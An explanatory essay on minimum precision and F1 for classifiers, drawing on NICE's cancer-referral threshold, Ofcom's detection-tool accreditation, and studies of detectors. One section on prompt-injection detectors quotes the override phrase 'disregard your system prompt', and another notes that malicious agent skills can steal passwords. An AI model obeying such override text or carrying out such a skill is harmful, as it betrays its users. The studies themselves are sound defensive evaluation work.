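The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) writes guidelines for the health service in England. Its guideline on suspected cancer lists the symptoms that justify an urgent referral from a general practitioner to a specialist, or an urgent test such as a brain scan or an endoscopy. The list works as a screening classifier, and a symptom normally qualifies if more than 3% of the patients who have it turn out to have cancer.

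The previous guideline had no consistent standard. NICE says the guideline's recommendations reflected a "disparate range" of cancer risks, few of them below 5%. The committee wanted to improve diagnosis and thought this required a minimum below 5%. But a lower minimum meant more spending and more investigations of people without cancer, and the committee settled on 3%. That means accepting about 32 investigations that find no cancer for each one that does, compared with 19 at a minimum of 5%.

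Because NICE applies the minimum to each symptom separately, referrals as a whole should be right more than 3% of the time. Separate minimums also partly prevent a good average from hiding a group of flags that do more harm than good.

The committee also allowed exceptions to the 3% minimum. It recommended action at lower risks for children and young people, without setting another figure. It did not apply the minimum to tests that GPs can routinely order, such as chest X-rays and some blood tests, or to non-urgent tests and routine referrals. These exceptions fit the cost rule, since a chest X-ray does less harm than an endoscopy, and finding a child's cancer early may save many more years of life.

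Some symptoms with a precision below 3% can still lead to a referral after a second check. The committee thought that certain lumps and patches in the mouth fell below that threshold, so it recommended that a dentist examine them first and refer only the patients who still looked likely to have cancer. The British Dental Association objected that this delays diagnosis, and that some patients can't find or afford a dentist. In its *Stakeholder consultation comments table* for a 2019 review of the guideline, NICE replied that avoiding unnecessary referrals outweighed the risk of a short delay. NICE didn't address there the patients who never reach a dentist, whose cancers the extra step may miss.

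Whether a symptom qualifies also depends on what counts as a correct flag. A symptom that carries a 1% risk of each of four cancers falls below the 3% minimum for each, but the patient's risk of having one of the four is about 4%. NICE therefore has a separate category for symptoms that don't point to a particular part of the body. Unexplained weight loss, appetite loss and blood clots in deep veins all exceed 3% when the risks of different cancers are combined.

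### The case against NICE's figure

In its 2019 replies, NICE called the 3% a "consensus threshold" and a pragmatic choice that people consulted on the guideline had found broadly reasonable. NICE also explained that the committee did not use negative predictive value, the share of unflagged patients who are free of the disease, because cancer is rare among people who visit a GP and the absence of a symptom can't rule it out. A high negative predictive value means little in this setting, because if 1% of patients have cancer, a rule that flags nobody has a negative predictive value of 99%.

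The Association of Breast Surgery complained in the same review that breast referrals were growing beyond what many clinics could handle and drawing resources away from treatment. A minimum precision doesn't limit the number of flags. Each wrong referral also does more harm when clinics are full, because it delays care for someone else. A minimum that made sense when clinics had spare capacity may then be too low.

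The epidemiologist Julia Hippisley-Cox wrote that the committee had "not presented a cogent argument" for a 3% threshold based on simple combinations of symptoms. Hippisley-Cox has an interest in the dispute because she leads the development of QCancer, a competing tool that estimates a patient's risk from symptoms and risk factors together. The criticism is partly about recall, since nobody knew what share of cancers the list would catch. It might miss high-risk patients while sending too many low-risk ones for tests.

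The choice of 3% over 2% or 4% is largely a value judgement, which a committee can reasonably settle by consensus. Researchers have since studied referral at 2% and 1%, which a later section covers. The criticism of the method is harder to answer. NICE says that most risk factors don't affect how cancer presents, and that only age and, for lung cancer, smoking significantly changed how well symptoms predicted it. But a risk factor can make a cancer more common without changing its symptoms. If a symptom has a precision of 2% and a family history doubles the prevalence, the symptom's precision among people with that history is 3.9%, above the 3% minimum, provided its likelihood ratio stays the same. NICE accepted this reasoning for asbestos, which it included because exposure greatly increases the risk of mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the lungs and other organs.

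### The UK standards for detecting illegal content

The Online Safety Act 2023 lets Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, order an online service to use accredited technology to find terrorism content or child sexual exploitation and abuse (CSEA) content. For CSEA, the order can cover private messages. To be accredited, a technology must meet minimum standards of accuracy that the government approves on Ofcom's advice. In May, Ofcom's *Accreditation for terrorism/CSEA content detection technology* (2026) included a draft of those standards, which ministers could change. The UK government published the final version, *Minimum standards of accuracy in the detection of terrorism and CSEA content* (2026), on 4 September.

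The draft describes an audit of paperwork in which a developer answers questions about 16 objectives, grouped under four principles: technical performance, fairness, robustness and maintainability. An assessor gives each answer 5 points if the evidence is "robust and comprehensive", 1 point if it has notable limitations, and 0 if it is missing, inadequate or apparently misleading. The score for an objective or a principle is the points earned as a percentage of the maximum.

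| What the assessor scores | Minimum out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Performance metrics (one objective) | 80 |
| Each of the other 15 objectives | 40 |
| Each of the four principles | 60 |
| Overall score | 60 |

The overall minimum makes no difference. The overall score is a weighted average of the four principle scores, so if each of those is at least 60, the average must be too.

The large gap between 1 point and 5 makes the audit demanding. A developer whose evidence has notable limitations on every question scores only 20 out of 100. Five of Ofcom's illustrative questions cover performance metrics, for a maximum of 25 points. A score of 80 out of 100 requires 20 of those points, so a developer needs full marks on at least four of the five questions.

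The points measure the quality of the evidence, so a score of 80 does not mean that the technology is 80% accurate. The draft defines the false-positive rate and requires developers to test for it, but it sets neither a maximum rate nor a minimum precision. In the illustrative questions, the false-positive rate is the only mandatory metric, while precision, recall and F1 are examples of others that a developer might report. A developer that thoroughly documents a false-positive rate of 1% could earn 5 points for that answer, while one that reports a rate of 0.01% from a small, narrow test could earn only 1.

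Assessors have some room to reject a poor tool. Its test results must show that it can detect the relevant content, and the developer must have used those results to decide that it suits its intended setting. But without a number, each assessor has to decide how many mistakes are too many. With these five questions, a developer could also score zero on the one that asks for the false-positive rate, get full marks on the other four, and still reach 80. The final questions may differ, though, and a developer with nothing to report about false positives would probably struggle with the others too.

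### Why Ofcom rejected independent testing

In December 2024, Ofcom consulted on whether to use the audit alone or add independent performance testing, in which Ofcom or a contractor would run similar technologies on the same data. For the testing, Ofcom proposed to calculate benchmarked thresholds for ten metrics, including precision, recall, F1 and the false-positive rate.

MLex's *UK regulator sets out standards for online child abuse, terrorism detection tools* (2026) reports that Ofcom rejected mandatory independent testing "for now" in May 2026, citing legal, technical and cost concerns. Building a test set is legally difficult because possessing much child sexual exploitation and abuse (CSEA) material is a crime unless a specific legal defence applies. Ofcom had expected to need special agreements with law enforcement agencies to obtain the material.

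Cost mattered partly because accreditation is voluntary. In its replies to the consultation, Ofcom says that independent testing might deter applicants by adding cost and complexity. If no technology won accreditation, Ofcom could not order a service to use one. In its impact assessment, Ofcom says that it tried to keep the standards "no higher than is necessary", including by leaving out independent testing. If nothing passed even then, it says, the likely reason would be that no applicant had accurate enough technology. But an accurate tool can also fail an audit of evidence if its developer lacks the money or the data to document it well.

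The people and organizations that responded wanted different things:

- Google asked for flexibility over which metrics applicants submit. Several respondents, including the trade body Ukie and the detection companies Cyacomb and Videntifier, worried about cost or complexity.
- The National Crime Agency (NCA) wanted test sets with an explicit ratio of harmless to illegal content, and suggested that testing every technology on the same real material could build trust.
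- X asked for continuous evaluation, including on its own platform rather than on hypothetical services.
- Big Brother Watch and the Open Rights Group, which campaign for privacy and free expression, said that accreditation did too little to protect human rights. Other respondents warned that automated tools produce false positives because they can't understand context.

Ofcom responded to concerns about users' rights by raising the minimum score for performance metrics above the minimum for other objectives, requiring comprehensive testing of the false-positive rate, and making every objective compulsory, so that a high score on one can't make up for failure on another.

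Ofcom rejected the NCA's fixed ratio, partly because, even if it prescribed the test data, it couldn't easily tell whether developers had run the tests honestly. A developer could process the data before or after the test to make the results look better. This is a strong objection to prescribing a dataset for developers' own tests, but it applies equally to the false-positive rates that developers report in the audit. Independent testing would have dealt with it. Ofcom's sample questions do reserve full marks on overall performance for independently verified results, which encourages developers to arrange outside testing without requiring it.

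Even with independent testing, a single minimum precision would not have been meaningful. Ofcom said it might put a higher proportion of illegal material in the test set than most services contain, to test detection properly. That alone would make precision higher in the test than in use. Ofcom also wanted extra hard negatives, such as adult pornography or religious material, which would tend to raise the measured false-positive rate. The useful results would have been recall and the false-positive rate on each kind of content.

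### A cap on false positives or a minimum precision

A rule can set a numerical standard by capping the false-positive rate or requiring a minimum precision. The table compares four services using a classifier with 80% recall and a 0.1% false-positive rate. The last column shows the false-positive rate the classifier would need on each service for half its flags to be correct.

| Illegal items | Correct flags per million items | Wrong flags per million items | Precision | Rate needed for 50% precision |
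|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 8,000 | 990 | 89% | 0.81% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 800 | 999 | 44% | 0.08% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 80 | 1,000 | 7% | 0.008% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 8 | 1,000 | 0.8% | 0.0008% |

The classifier meets a cap of 0.1% on the share of harmless items wrongly flagged on all four services, so a regulator could test it once, before knowing who will use it. The cap also gives people who post only legal content a similar level of protection whichever service they use. But it doesn't limit the share of flags that are wrong, which ranges from 11% to more than 99%. A low rate per item also doesn't necessarily mean a low rate per person. At 0.1%, someone who posts 1,000 harmless items a year can expect about one wrong flag.

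A minimum precision of 50% would limit wrong flags to half of all flags, but only the first of the four services could use this classifier. To apply the minimum, a regulator has to know how common illegal content is on each service and what happens after a flag. Ofcom asks in its sample application form whether the technology needs human review of all, some or none of what it detects. A minimum suitable for automatic removal may be needlessly strict for a tool that only sends items to a moderator.

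NICE could choose one minimum precision because it knew the patients, the setting and the action. When Ofcom accredits a technology, it doesn't know which service will use it, so it had good reason to leave out a minimum precision. That doesn't rule out a cap on the false-positive rate. Ofcom wanted standards that would suit many kinds of technology, and a single cap might not. A cap loose enough for software that judges the meaning of a text could be far too loose for hash matching, which compares files with a database of known illegal material. Separate caps for each type of technology would avoid this.

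A cap would still need some checking on each service, because some services have many more hard negatives than others. For a detector of child abuse images, a pornography site would be one such service.

Ofcom could apply a minimum precision later, when it considers an order to a particular service. It must first commission an expert report, which may cover how common the illegal content is on that service. It also expects to consider evidence on the technology's false-positive rate. If it also had an estimate of recall, it could calculate the expected precision and compare it with a minimum suited to that service.

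Standards without numbers may also face a legal objection. In *Ofcom's proactive technology measures*, the lawyer Graham Smith (2025) criticized a separate Ofcom proposal for some large platforms to assess detection technology for fraud, grooming and other offences against qualitative criteria. Human rights law requires restrictions on speech to follow rules whose effect people can foresee. Smith argues that users must be able to predict with reasonable certainty whether a platform is likely to block a post, and that even a small number of false positives can interfere disproportionately with free expression. A minimum precision would meet only part of this objection, because it would limit how often removals are wrong overall but would not help a user predict what will happen to a particular post.

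Automated detection is likely to become more common even without orders from Ofcom. In *Updates to Ofcom's Online Safety Codes of Practice* (November 2026), the online safety minister, Ian Murray, told Parliament that Ofcom was recommending technology that detects previously unidentified images of child sexual abuse. Such technology can't match files to a database of known images, so its false-positive rate matters even more.

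### Scaling the requirement to risk

Regulators of medical devices already demand more evidence for riskier products. In *How accurate do you want it?*, Sternini, Ravizza and Cabitza (2020) argue that riskier diagnostic AI should also have to be more accurate. They propose four classes, based on the harm that a wrong or delayed diagnosis could do, with the required accuracy rising from one class to the next.

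A review covered 59 papers on four conditions, one from each class, to see whether researchers already worked this way. The table gives the average results and the share of papers that stated an accuracy requirement beyond a comparison with similar systems.

| Risk class | Condition | Average accuracy | Average recall | Papers stating a requirement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-serious | Psoriasis | 0.86 | 0.75 | 14% |
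| Serious | Knee osteoarthritis | 0.77 | 0.81 | 28% |
| Critical | Breast cancer | 0.76 | 0.87 | 29% |
| Public health threat | Influenza outbreaks | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0% |

Recall rose with risk across all four classes, but accuracy did not. Sternini and colleagues suggest that developers favoured recall where missing a case would be most serious. The averages come from small groups of papers with different tasks and test sets, so they are weak evidence for that explanation. More importantly, only about 13 of the 59 papers stated how accurate their system needed to be (last column). Without a stated requirement, favourable descriptions meant little. For example, one psoriasis model had an accuracy of 49%, yet its developers described it in mildly positive terms.

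Sternini and colleagues suggest using the average performance of existing models as a rough minimum for each class. This would stop developers from releasing tools worse than those already available, but those tools may not be good enough, as the pretrial risk tools show.

Risk class can't determine a minimum precision by itself, because the harm of a missed case lowers the minimum while the harm of a wrong flag raises it. Cancer is in the critical class, yet NICE accepts a precision of 3%, because missing a cancer can be fatal and an unnecessary referral usually does much less harm. A scheme based on risk would therefore need to classify the action that follows a flag as well as the condition.

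Banks check the models they use to make decisions under a set of rules called model risk management. A 2024 proposal adapted these rules to language models, when developers had many metrics for judging a model's answers but little guidance on what score was good enough. In this procedure, a developer first identifies the application's risks and how much risk its stakeholders will tolerate, then uses labelled examples and statistical methods to choose a threshold. The proposal demonstrated this on faithfulness, a metric that measures whether the text given to the model supports its answer.

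Setting the minimum precision before seeing a classifier's results makes it harder to choose a convenient minimum afterward. The choice still depends on whose tolerance for wrong flags counts, since a bank's managers may accept more of them than its customers would.

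## Precision or F1 as the measure for deployment

Suppose two classifiers screen the same 10,000 cases, 500 of which are positive. Classifier A has 90% recall and a 5% false-positive rate, and B has 50% recall and a 0.5% false-positive rate.

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| True positives | 450 | 250 |
| False positives | 475 | about 48 |
| Missed positives | 50 | 250 |
| Precision | 49% | 84% |
| F1 | 0.632 | 0.627 |

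A and B have almost identical F1 scores, but A catches 200 more positives and makes about 428 more false flags, or about 2.1 for each extra positive. A is therefore better only if missing a positive does more than about 2.1 times as much harm as a false flag. That is probably true if a flag leads to a quick check by a moderator, but probably not if it closes someone's account. F1 can't show which classifier is better because its formula doesn't include the harm of either error.

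Precision alone doesn't determine which classifier to deploy either, since B has the higher precision however harmful a miss is. But a developer can use the cost rule to derive a minimum precision from a judgement about harm, and there is no comparable way to derive a minimum F1.

### The exchange rate hidden in F1

The harmonic mean of precision and recall simplifies to

F1 = 2 × true positives / (flags + positives)

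For A, F1 is 900 / (925 + 500). Suppose the classifier adds one more flag, with probability x of being correct. On average the numerator rises by 2x and the denominator by 1, so F1 rises if 2x is greater than the current F1 and falls if 2x is smaller. Lowering the cut-off therefore improves F1 until the lowest-scoring flags' probability of being correct drops to half of F1. If scores are reliable probabilities, the cut-off that maximises F1 is half the best F1, a result Lipton and colleagues published in 2014.

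Choosing a cut-off by F1 therefore sets an exchange rate between the two kinds of error:

| Best F1 | Chance that the lowest-scoring flag is correct | False flags traded for one more true positive |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 47.5% | 1.1 |
| 0.63 | 31.5% | 2.2 |
| 0.31 | 15.5% | 5.5 |
| 0.10 | 5% | 19 |

At an F1 of 0.63, the rate is 2.2 false flags for each extra catch, which is why A and B score almost the same. Nobody chose that rate; it depends on how good the classifier is, and it rises as the classifier gets worse. It never falls below 1, because F1 can't exceed 1. If a wrong flag does nine times as much harm as a miss, even the lowest-scoring flags should have a 90% chance of being correct, but tuning for F1 lowers the cut-off to 50% or less.

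F1 can be written as an ordinary weighted average of precision and recall. *An interpretable alternative to the F1 measure* (Sumpter, 2026) cites Hand and Christen's finding that the weights then depend on the classifier being evaluated and not on the problem. The weight on precision is flags / (flags + positives), and the rest goes to recall. The weights are 65% on precision and 35% on recall for A, and 37% and 63% for B, so comparing the two by F1 judges them by different standards.

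### F1 on the wrong test set

A program that flags everything has perfect recall and a precision equal to the prevalence p, so its F1 is 2p / (1 + p). That is 0.10 at 5% prevalence but 0.67 when half the cases are positive. In *GATE AI*, a report on their own detector of attacks on chatbots, Goehausen and Sousa (2026) give this baseline as 0.844 for their 12,111 test prompts, which means that about 73% of the prompts were attacks. Their detector scored about 0.986. But a reader might think an F1 of 0.84 from another detector on the same prompts was respectable, even though flagging every prompt would score as well.

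Prevalence can also reverse the ranking of two classifiers by F1. The table keeps the recall and false-positive rates of A and B fixed.

| Prevalence | F1 of A | F1 of B | False flags per extra positive that A catches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.92 | 0.66 | 0.1 |
| 5% | 0.63 | 0.63 | 2.1 |
| 1% | 0.26 | 0.50 | 11 |

Some change in the F1 ranking is reasonable, because each extra positive that A catches comes with more false flags as positives become rarer. But a developer might compare the two on a balanced benchmark, where A scores much higher on F1, and then deploy A at 1% prevalence, where 85% of its flags are wrong. Ranking by precision avoids this particular mistake, because B comes first at every prevalence.

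Something similar happened in a test of AI-image detectors. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (Singh, Verma and colleagues, 2026) compared an ensemble of five scores from three detectors with the best of those scores used alone, on 1,000 real photographs of faces and 1,000 AI-made ones.

| | Single detector | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 90.1% | 96.0% |
| False-positive rate | 0.7% | 6.6% |
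| F1 on the test set | 0.944 | 0.948 |
| Precision on the test set | 99.2% | 93.6% |
| Precision at 1% prevalence | 57% | 13% |
| Precision at 0.1% prevalence | 11% | 1.4% |

The ensemble and the single detector had the same accuracy, 94.7%, and the ensemble had a slightly higher F1. Among 10,000 images of which 1% were AI-made, the ensemble would catch about six more fakes than the single detector but would raise 584 more false alarms. The ensemble would be the better choice only if missing a fake were about 99 times as bad as flagging a real photograph as fake.

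The balanced test set partly explains this result, since recalculating F1 at 1% prevalence gives 0.69 for the single detector and 0.23 for the ensemble. The comparison also used a cut-off of 0.5 for both, and a higher one would have reduced the ensemble's false alarms. The figures also don't show how well either detector would work on other images. The real and AI-made faces had different JPEG compression settings, so a program could have told them apart by compression alone, and on a second set of 80 screenshots neither detector's performance was distinguishable from chance.

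### High F1 and a third of harmless questions blocked

Shire and Kim (2026), in *PIDS-Bench*, tested detectors of prompt injection, text that tries to make an AI system ignore its instructions, such as a command hidden in an email. They trained three detectors and set each one's cut-off to maximise F1 on a separate set of prompts. They ran the detectors on 872 harmless prompts from public collections, chosen because they dealt with subjects such as security or the instructions given to chatbots.

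| Detector | F1 on the ordinary test set | Harmless security-related prompts flagged | Lowest share flagged at any cut-off with F1 of at least 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word-frequency model | 0.967 | 45% | 24% |
| DistilBERT | 0.983 | 47% | 28% |
| DeBERTa | 0.988 | 33% | 23% |

For example, the word-frequency model gave a score of 0.72 to a harmless request to explain why the phrase "disregard your system prompt" is risky. Changing the cut-off could not solve the problem, because DeBERTa gave a score of at least 0.9 to almost a third of a larger set of harmless prompts that included such requests. A cut-off high enough to spare them would also miss attacks.

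Shire and Kim retrained the detectors with 419 extra harmless prompts written to resemble attacks. DeBERTa then flagged 0.1% of other prompts written in the same way, down from 48%, but it still flagged 31.0% of the prompts from public collections, down from 31.4%. F1 on the ordinary test set rose only from 0.988 to 0.989, so a developer tracking F1 would have noticed neither the improvement nor the remaining problem.

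Measuring precision on the same test set wouldn't have revealed the problem either, because that set contained too few prompts of this kind. The remedy is to add hard negatives to the test set, whichever measure the developer uses. By adjusting precision for prevalence, the developer can estimate what share of the flags would be wrong. DeBERTa's precision would be 89% if one prompt in 10 were an attack, 43% if one in 100 were, and 7% if one in 1,000 were.

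Those figures apply only if harmless traffic resembles the ordinary test set. If 5% of harmless prompts were like the security-related ones, DeBERTa's precision at 1% prevalence would fall from 43% to about 26%. Shire and Kim warn that a developer can't predict the false-positive rate in use from their difficult prompts without knowing how common such prompts are.

### What precision leaves out

Shire and Kim's study also shows the risk of relying on precision alone. Its baseline, a simple program that flags prompts matching a list of suspicious phrases, had 100% precision on the ordinary test set but caught only 3.5% of the attacks, giving it an F1 of 0.067. It would have met any minimum for precision, but an acceptance test based on F1 would have rejected it.

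Even its perfect precision was misleading, because the same program flagged 23% of 1,472 harmless prompts designed to look suspicious. A classifier that flags very little on an ordinary test has few chances to be wrong, so a developer can learn little from its precision there.

F1 also has an advantage over some alternative measures because it ignores true negatives. Critics object to this, but precision ignores them too, and Sumpter counts it in F1's favour. In one of Sumpter's simulations, adding thousands of easy negatives raised the area under the ROC curve from 0.68 to 0.96, although the classifier was no better at separating positives from the difficult negatives.

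The stronger argument for F1 is that it includes recall, and in some settings a miss is by far the worst error. One example is screening the "skills" that people share for AI agents, which are instruction files for tasks such as managing files or querying a service. A malicious skill can steal passwords from everyone who installs it. In *SkillScreen*, Huang, Quan and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to screen skills before anyone installs them, and chose its cut-off to catch 99% of the malicious ones. On kinds of attack absent from its training, the model caught between 98.7% and 99.1%, and sent 20% to 24% of harmless skills to human reviewers. They describe it as "a triage stage rather than an alarm". Its precision would be 34% if 10% of skills were malicious and 4.5% if 1% were.

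They also tested language models that judged each skill from a written prompt. The table applies their error rates to 10,000 skills, 100 of them malicious. It includes SkillScreen at its default cut-off and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which now has successors.

| Screen | Malicious skills caught | Harmless skills flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 72 | 69 | 51% |
| SkillScreen, default cut-off | 96 | 327 | 23% |
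| SkillScreen, cut-off for 99% recall | 99 | 2,079 | 4.5% |

A registry that required 50% precision would choose GPT-5.5 and let through 28 malicious skills. SkillScreen at its default cut-off catches about 24 more malicious skills but raises 257 more false flags, or about 11 for each additional malicious skill caught. If missing a malicious skill could compromise thousands of users and a false flag takes a few minutes to review, GPT-5.5 is the wrong choice. GPT-5.5 might also fail the 50% requirement on a larger test, because its false-positive rate is based on only about three wrong flags among 447 harmless skills.

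A recall target can be as arbitrary as a precision target. Moving from the default cut-off to one that gives 99% recall catches about three more malicious skills and sends 1,750 more harmless ones to reviewers, or roughly 500 for each extra catch. That may be worthwhile for a popular registry, but someone should make that decision explicitly. If 10% of skills were malicious, reviewers would receive about 47 more harmless skills for each extra catch.

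A recall target also doesn't limit reviewers' workload. On skills from unfamiliar sources, SkillScreen's recall stayed at about 99%, but it flagged 56% to 64% of the harmless ones. A registry that monitored only recall would not have noticed the problem until its reviewers were overwhelmed. KinyaMed's recall-only gate had the same weakness.

### Lost evidence in literature reviews

Researchers who write systematic reviews, which gather all the studies on a question, have a similar problem. They may have to screen thousands of abstracts to find a few dozen relevant papers. If a language model wrongly keeps a paper, someone wastes a few minutes reading it, but if it wrongly discards one, the review may lose that evidence permanently.

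Madeyski, Kitchenham and Shepperd (2026), in *LLM4SCREENLIT*, recommend that anyone testing these models give priority to "lost evidence", the share of relevant papers that the model discards, which equals one minus recall. They reanalysed an earlier test of 18 language models on three medical reviews. In 46 of the 54 results, the model had discarded more than half of the relevant papers. Two Llama models, both now old, had the same F1 on a review with about 4,500 papers, of which 172 were relevant:

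| | Llama3-Athene 70B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant papers found | 47 | 82 |
| Relevant papers lost | 125 | 90 |
| Irrelevant papers kept | 82 | 281 |
| Precision | 36% | 23% |
| Recall | 27% | 48% |
| F1 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| Cost if a lost paper counts as 10 irrelevant ones | 1,332 | 1,181 |

The smaller model finds 35 more relevant papers and keeps 199 more irrelevant ones, or 5.7 for each extra relevant paper. Madeyski and colleagues suggest, as a default, treating a missed relevant paper as 10 times as bad as an irrelevant one kept. By that ratio, the smaller model is better despite its lower precision. Both models easily exceed the 9% minimum precision that the ratio implies, so even a correctly derived minimum would not rule out the one that misses 73% of the relevant papers.

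Approving the smaller model might still be a mistake. If losing a relevant paper is more than 45 times as bad as reading an irrelevant one, people should read all 4,500 abstracts themselves. One of the studies that Madeyski and colleagues reviewed used a ratio of 30, at which using the model is still slightly better than reading everything. None of the five papers that claimed to measure how much work a model saved had accounted for the harm of losing relevant papers.

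One proposal is to rank models by a weighted version of the Matthews correlation coefficient, which measures how well a classifier's decisions correlate with the truth, using the counts of true and false positives and negatives. In one software engineering review of 9,695 papers, the most accurate model lost 63% of the relevant evidence, the model with the best unweighted coefficient lost 44%, and the model with the best weighted coefficient lost 6%.

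The cut-off with the better weighted coefficient doesn't always have the lower total cost, even when both measures use the same cost ratio. In another reanalysis, a higher cut-off lost two more relevant papers than a lower one and kept 18 fewer irrelevant ones. With a ratio of 10, its total cost was slightly higher, 177 against 175, but its weighted coefficient was much better, 0.330 against 0.195. Madeyski and colleagues explain that the coefficient also increases when more papers are correctly discarded. A team that has already agreed on a cost ratio can avoid the discrepancy by adding up the costs directly.

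### Minimums for both

Supporters of a minimum precision can answer most of these objections by also considering recall. For example, they can choose the classifier and cut-off with the highest recall among those that meet the minimum. The phrase-matching program would then lose to any usable detector that also met the minimum. With a minimum of 50%, classifier B passes and A fails by a little over one percentage point. Before choosing B, the developer should try raising A's cut-off slightly, which would probably bring its precision above 50% while keeping most of its recall.

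If the minimum is the break-even precision from the cost rule, maximising recall subject to that minimum can lower the cut-off until the flags together have no net benefit. A developer who knows the costs can avoid this by applying the minimum to the lowest-scoring flags. Maximising recall works better when the minimum comes from another limit, such as the share of false alarms that nurses will tolerate before they start ignoring alerts.

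The other way is to require a minimum for both precision and recall. Madeyski and colleagues cite a suggestion by Huotala and colleagues that models for screening papers should reach 95% recall with a precision of about 50%. In the review with 172 relevant papers, prevalence was 3.8%, so a model would need a false-positive rate of 3.8% or less to meet this target. The smaller Llama model had a false-positive rate of 6.5% and found only half as many relevant papers as the target requires.

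A pair of language models in another study reached 98% to 99% recall with 27% precision, which meets only the recall requirement. It's doubtful that this should count as a failure. At 3.8% prevalence, people reading everything would read about 26 papers for each relevant one, and 27% precision would reduce that to fewer than four. If the recall requirement is meant to avoid missing evidence, the precision requirement has to reflect how much the team has time to read, and many teams could read four papers for each relevant one.

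Any classifier with at least 50% precision and 80% recall has an F1 of at least 0.615, but a classifier can reach that F1 without meeting both minimums, because high recall can offset low precision and vice versa. A and B both exceed 0.615, yet A fails the precision requirement and B fails the recall requirement. An institution that needs both minimums should therefore state both instead of setting a minimum F1.

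Sometimes no available classifier meets both minimums. Adding a second, more precise stage can raise precision, but it can also discard true positives. Huang, Quan and colleagues considered having GPT-5.5 check SkillScreen's flags. On skills from unfamiliar sources, this would have reduced recall to about 43%, because GPT-5.5 itself missed most of the malicious skills. If people can't review the flags either, no available tool is ready for deployment.

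### F-beta

F-beta is a generalisation of F1 that lets the developer choose how much recall counts:

F-beta = (1 + β²) × true positives / (flags + β² × positives)

The Fβ score equals F1 when β is 1. A larger β gives more weight to recall, and a smaller one to precision. With a β of 2, classifier A scores 0.77 and B scores 0.54. With a β of 0.5, A scores 0.54 and B scores 0.74. The choice of β therefore determines which classifier scores higher, which at least makes the value judgement explicit.

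*Deployment-Centered Evaluation* (Unell, Fuentes et al., 2026) used F-beta to adapt one classifier to two purposes. Staff at an academic medical center can ask a language model questions inside the patient-record system and rate its replies thumbs up or thumbs down. The classifier predicts, before the model replies, whether the user will reject the answer. If a rejection is very likely, the system could withhold the reply, which is acceptable only if the prediction is usually right. Adding a warning or running an extra check is a milder response, and a wrong prediction then does little harm.

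For each β, the researchers chose a cut-off on earlier data and tested it on 427 later questions, 168 of which ended in a rejection. The last column is calculated from their results in the same way as the exchange rate for F1. One more flag raises F-beta only if its chance of being correct exceeds F-beta / (1 + β²).

| β | Flags | Correct flags | Precision | Recall | Chance of rejection above which one more flag raises F-beta |
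|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 25 | 22 | 88% | 13% | 80% |
| 0.5 | 135 | 80 | 59% | 48% | 45% |
| 1 | 263 | 138 | 52% | 82% | 32% |
| 2 | 346 | 158 | 46% | 94% | 16% |
| 4 | 415 | 167 | 40% | 99% | 5% |

With a β of 0.12, the system would have withheld only three of the 259 replies that users liked. It would have withheld 125 of them with F1, so F1 would have been a poor measure for this purpose.

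With a β of 4, the classifier reached 99% recall and an F-beta of 0.915, but it flagged 415 of the 427 questions. Flagging all of them would have scored 0.917. At that setting, the hospital might as well drop the classifier and run the extra check on every reply. A developer who reports F-beta should also report the score for flagging everything, particularly when β is large.

Unell and colleagues had ratings for only 1.6% of all interactions, and people with strong reactions may have been more likely to leave one. If users would reject 10% of all replies instead of the 39% in the test, the same error rates would reduce precision from 88% to about 56%, and the system would withhold almost as many good replies as bad ones.

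F-beta is better than F1 for deployment because someone has to choose β, but few people could explain why β should be 0.12 rather than 0.2. The same β can also imply different exchange rates, because the rate in the last column depends on how well the classifier performs. A doctor could more easily say how sure the system should be before it withholds a reply. If the answer is 80%, the developer can use that as the minimum precision for the lowest-scoring flags and doesn't need to choose β.

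### Where F1 remains reasonable

F1 is a convenient summary while a team is developing a classifier and comparing many versions on the same data. If the versions have a similar balance of precision and recall, any sensible measure will usually rank them in about the same order. F1 is also low for versions that flag almost nothing and, when positives are rare, for versions that flag almost everything. Once a few candidates remain, the team can consider the consequences of errors and set minimum requirements.

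F1 also suits tasks in which the two errors matter about equally and no particular person bears the consequences, such as a researcher counting how many news articles mention a strike. When F1 is high, one miss lowers it about as much as one false flag, so it roughly reflects the equal importance of the two errors.

People who find F1 hard to interpret have alternatives with a similar purpose. One is to set the cut-off so that the number of flags equals the number of positives, which makes precision, recall and F1 equal. Sumpter proposes a different cut-off, at which a randomly chosen positive is as likely as not to score higher than a randomly chosen flagged case, and reports the precision there. On a set of mammogram images, two classifiers with nearly the same area under the ROC curve differed by 13 percentage points on this measure. It is easier to explain than F1, but its standard cut-off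 is still based on the scores rather than the consequences of a flag. Sumpter suggests lowering the cut-off where misses are more harmful.

A high F1 can guarantee a minimum precision if the developer measured it at the same prevalence as in deployment. For a given F1, precision is lowest when recall is 100%, where it equals F1 / (2 − F1). An F1 of 0.95 therefore guarantees a precision of at least 90%, and an F1 of 0.67 guarantees at least 50%. An F1 of 0.63 is compatible with any precision from 46% to 100%. Requiring an F1 high enough to guarantee the minimum precision excludes every classifier that falls below that minimum, but it also rejects some that meet it, such as B, which has a precision of 84% but an F1 too low to guarantee 50%.

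## How much test data it takes to show that the minimum is met

If 16 of a classifier's 20 test flags are correct, its measured precision is 80%. Its true precision is the share of flags that would be correct over a very large number of similar cases, and the exact 95% confidence interval for it runs from about 56% to 94%. Intervals calculated this way contain the true value in at least 95% of repeated tests. This result therefore isn't enough to show that the classifier meets a minimum of 80%, or even 60%.

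Precision is the share of flags that are correct, so the sample size here is the 20 flags, whether the classifier screened 200 cases or 200,000 to produce them.

### How many flags are enough

A developer who only needs to rule out low precision can use a one-sided test. Suppose the minimum is 90% and every flag in the test is correct. A classifier with a precision of exactly 90% would get n flags right in a row with probability 0.9ⁿ, which first drops below 5% at 29 flags. A less precise classifier would be even less likely to get 29 right in a row. So 29 correct flags in a row establish, with 95% confidence, that precision is at least 90%. A 99% minimum requires 299, because 0.99ⁿ shrinks more slowly.

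A larger test leaves room for mistakes. These are the results that establish 90% precision:

| Flags tested | Wrong flags allowed | Measured precision needed |
|---|---|---|
| 29 | 0 | 100% |
| 46 | 1 | 97.8% |
| 61 | 2 | 96.7% |
| 180 | 11 | 93.9% |

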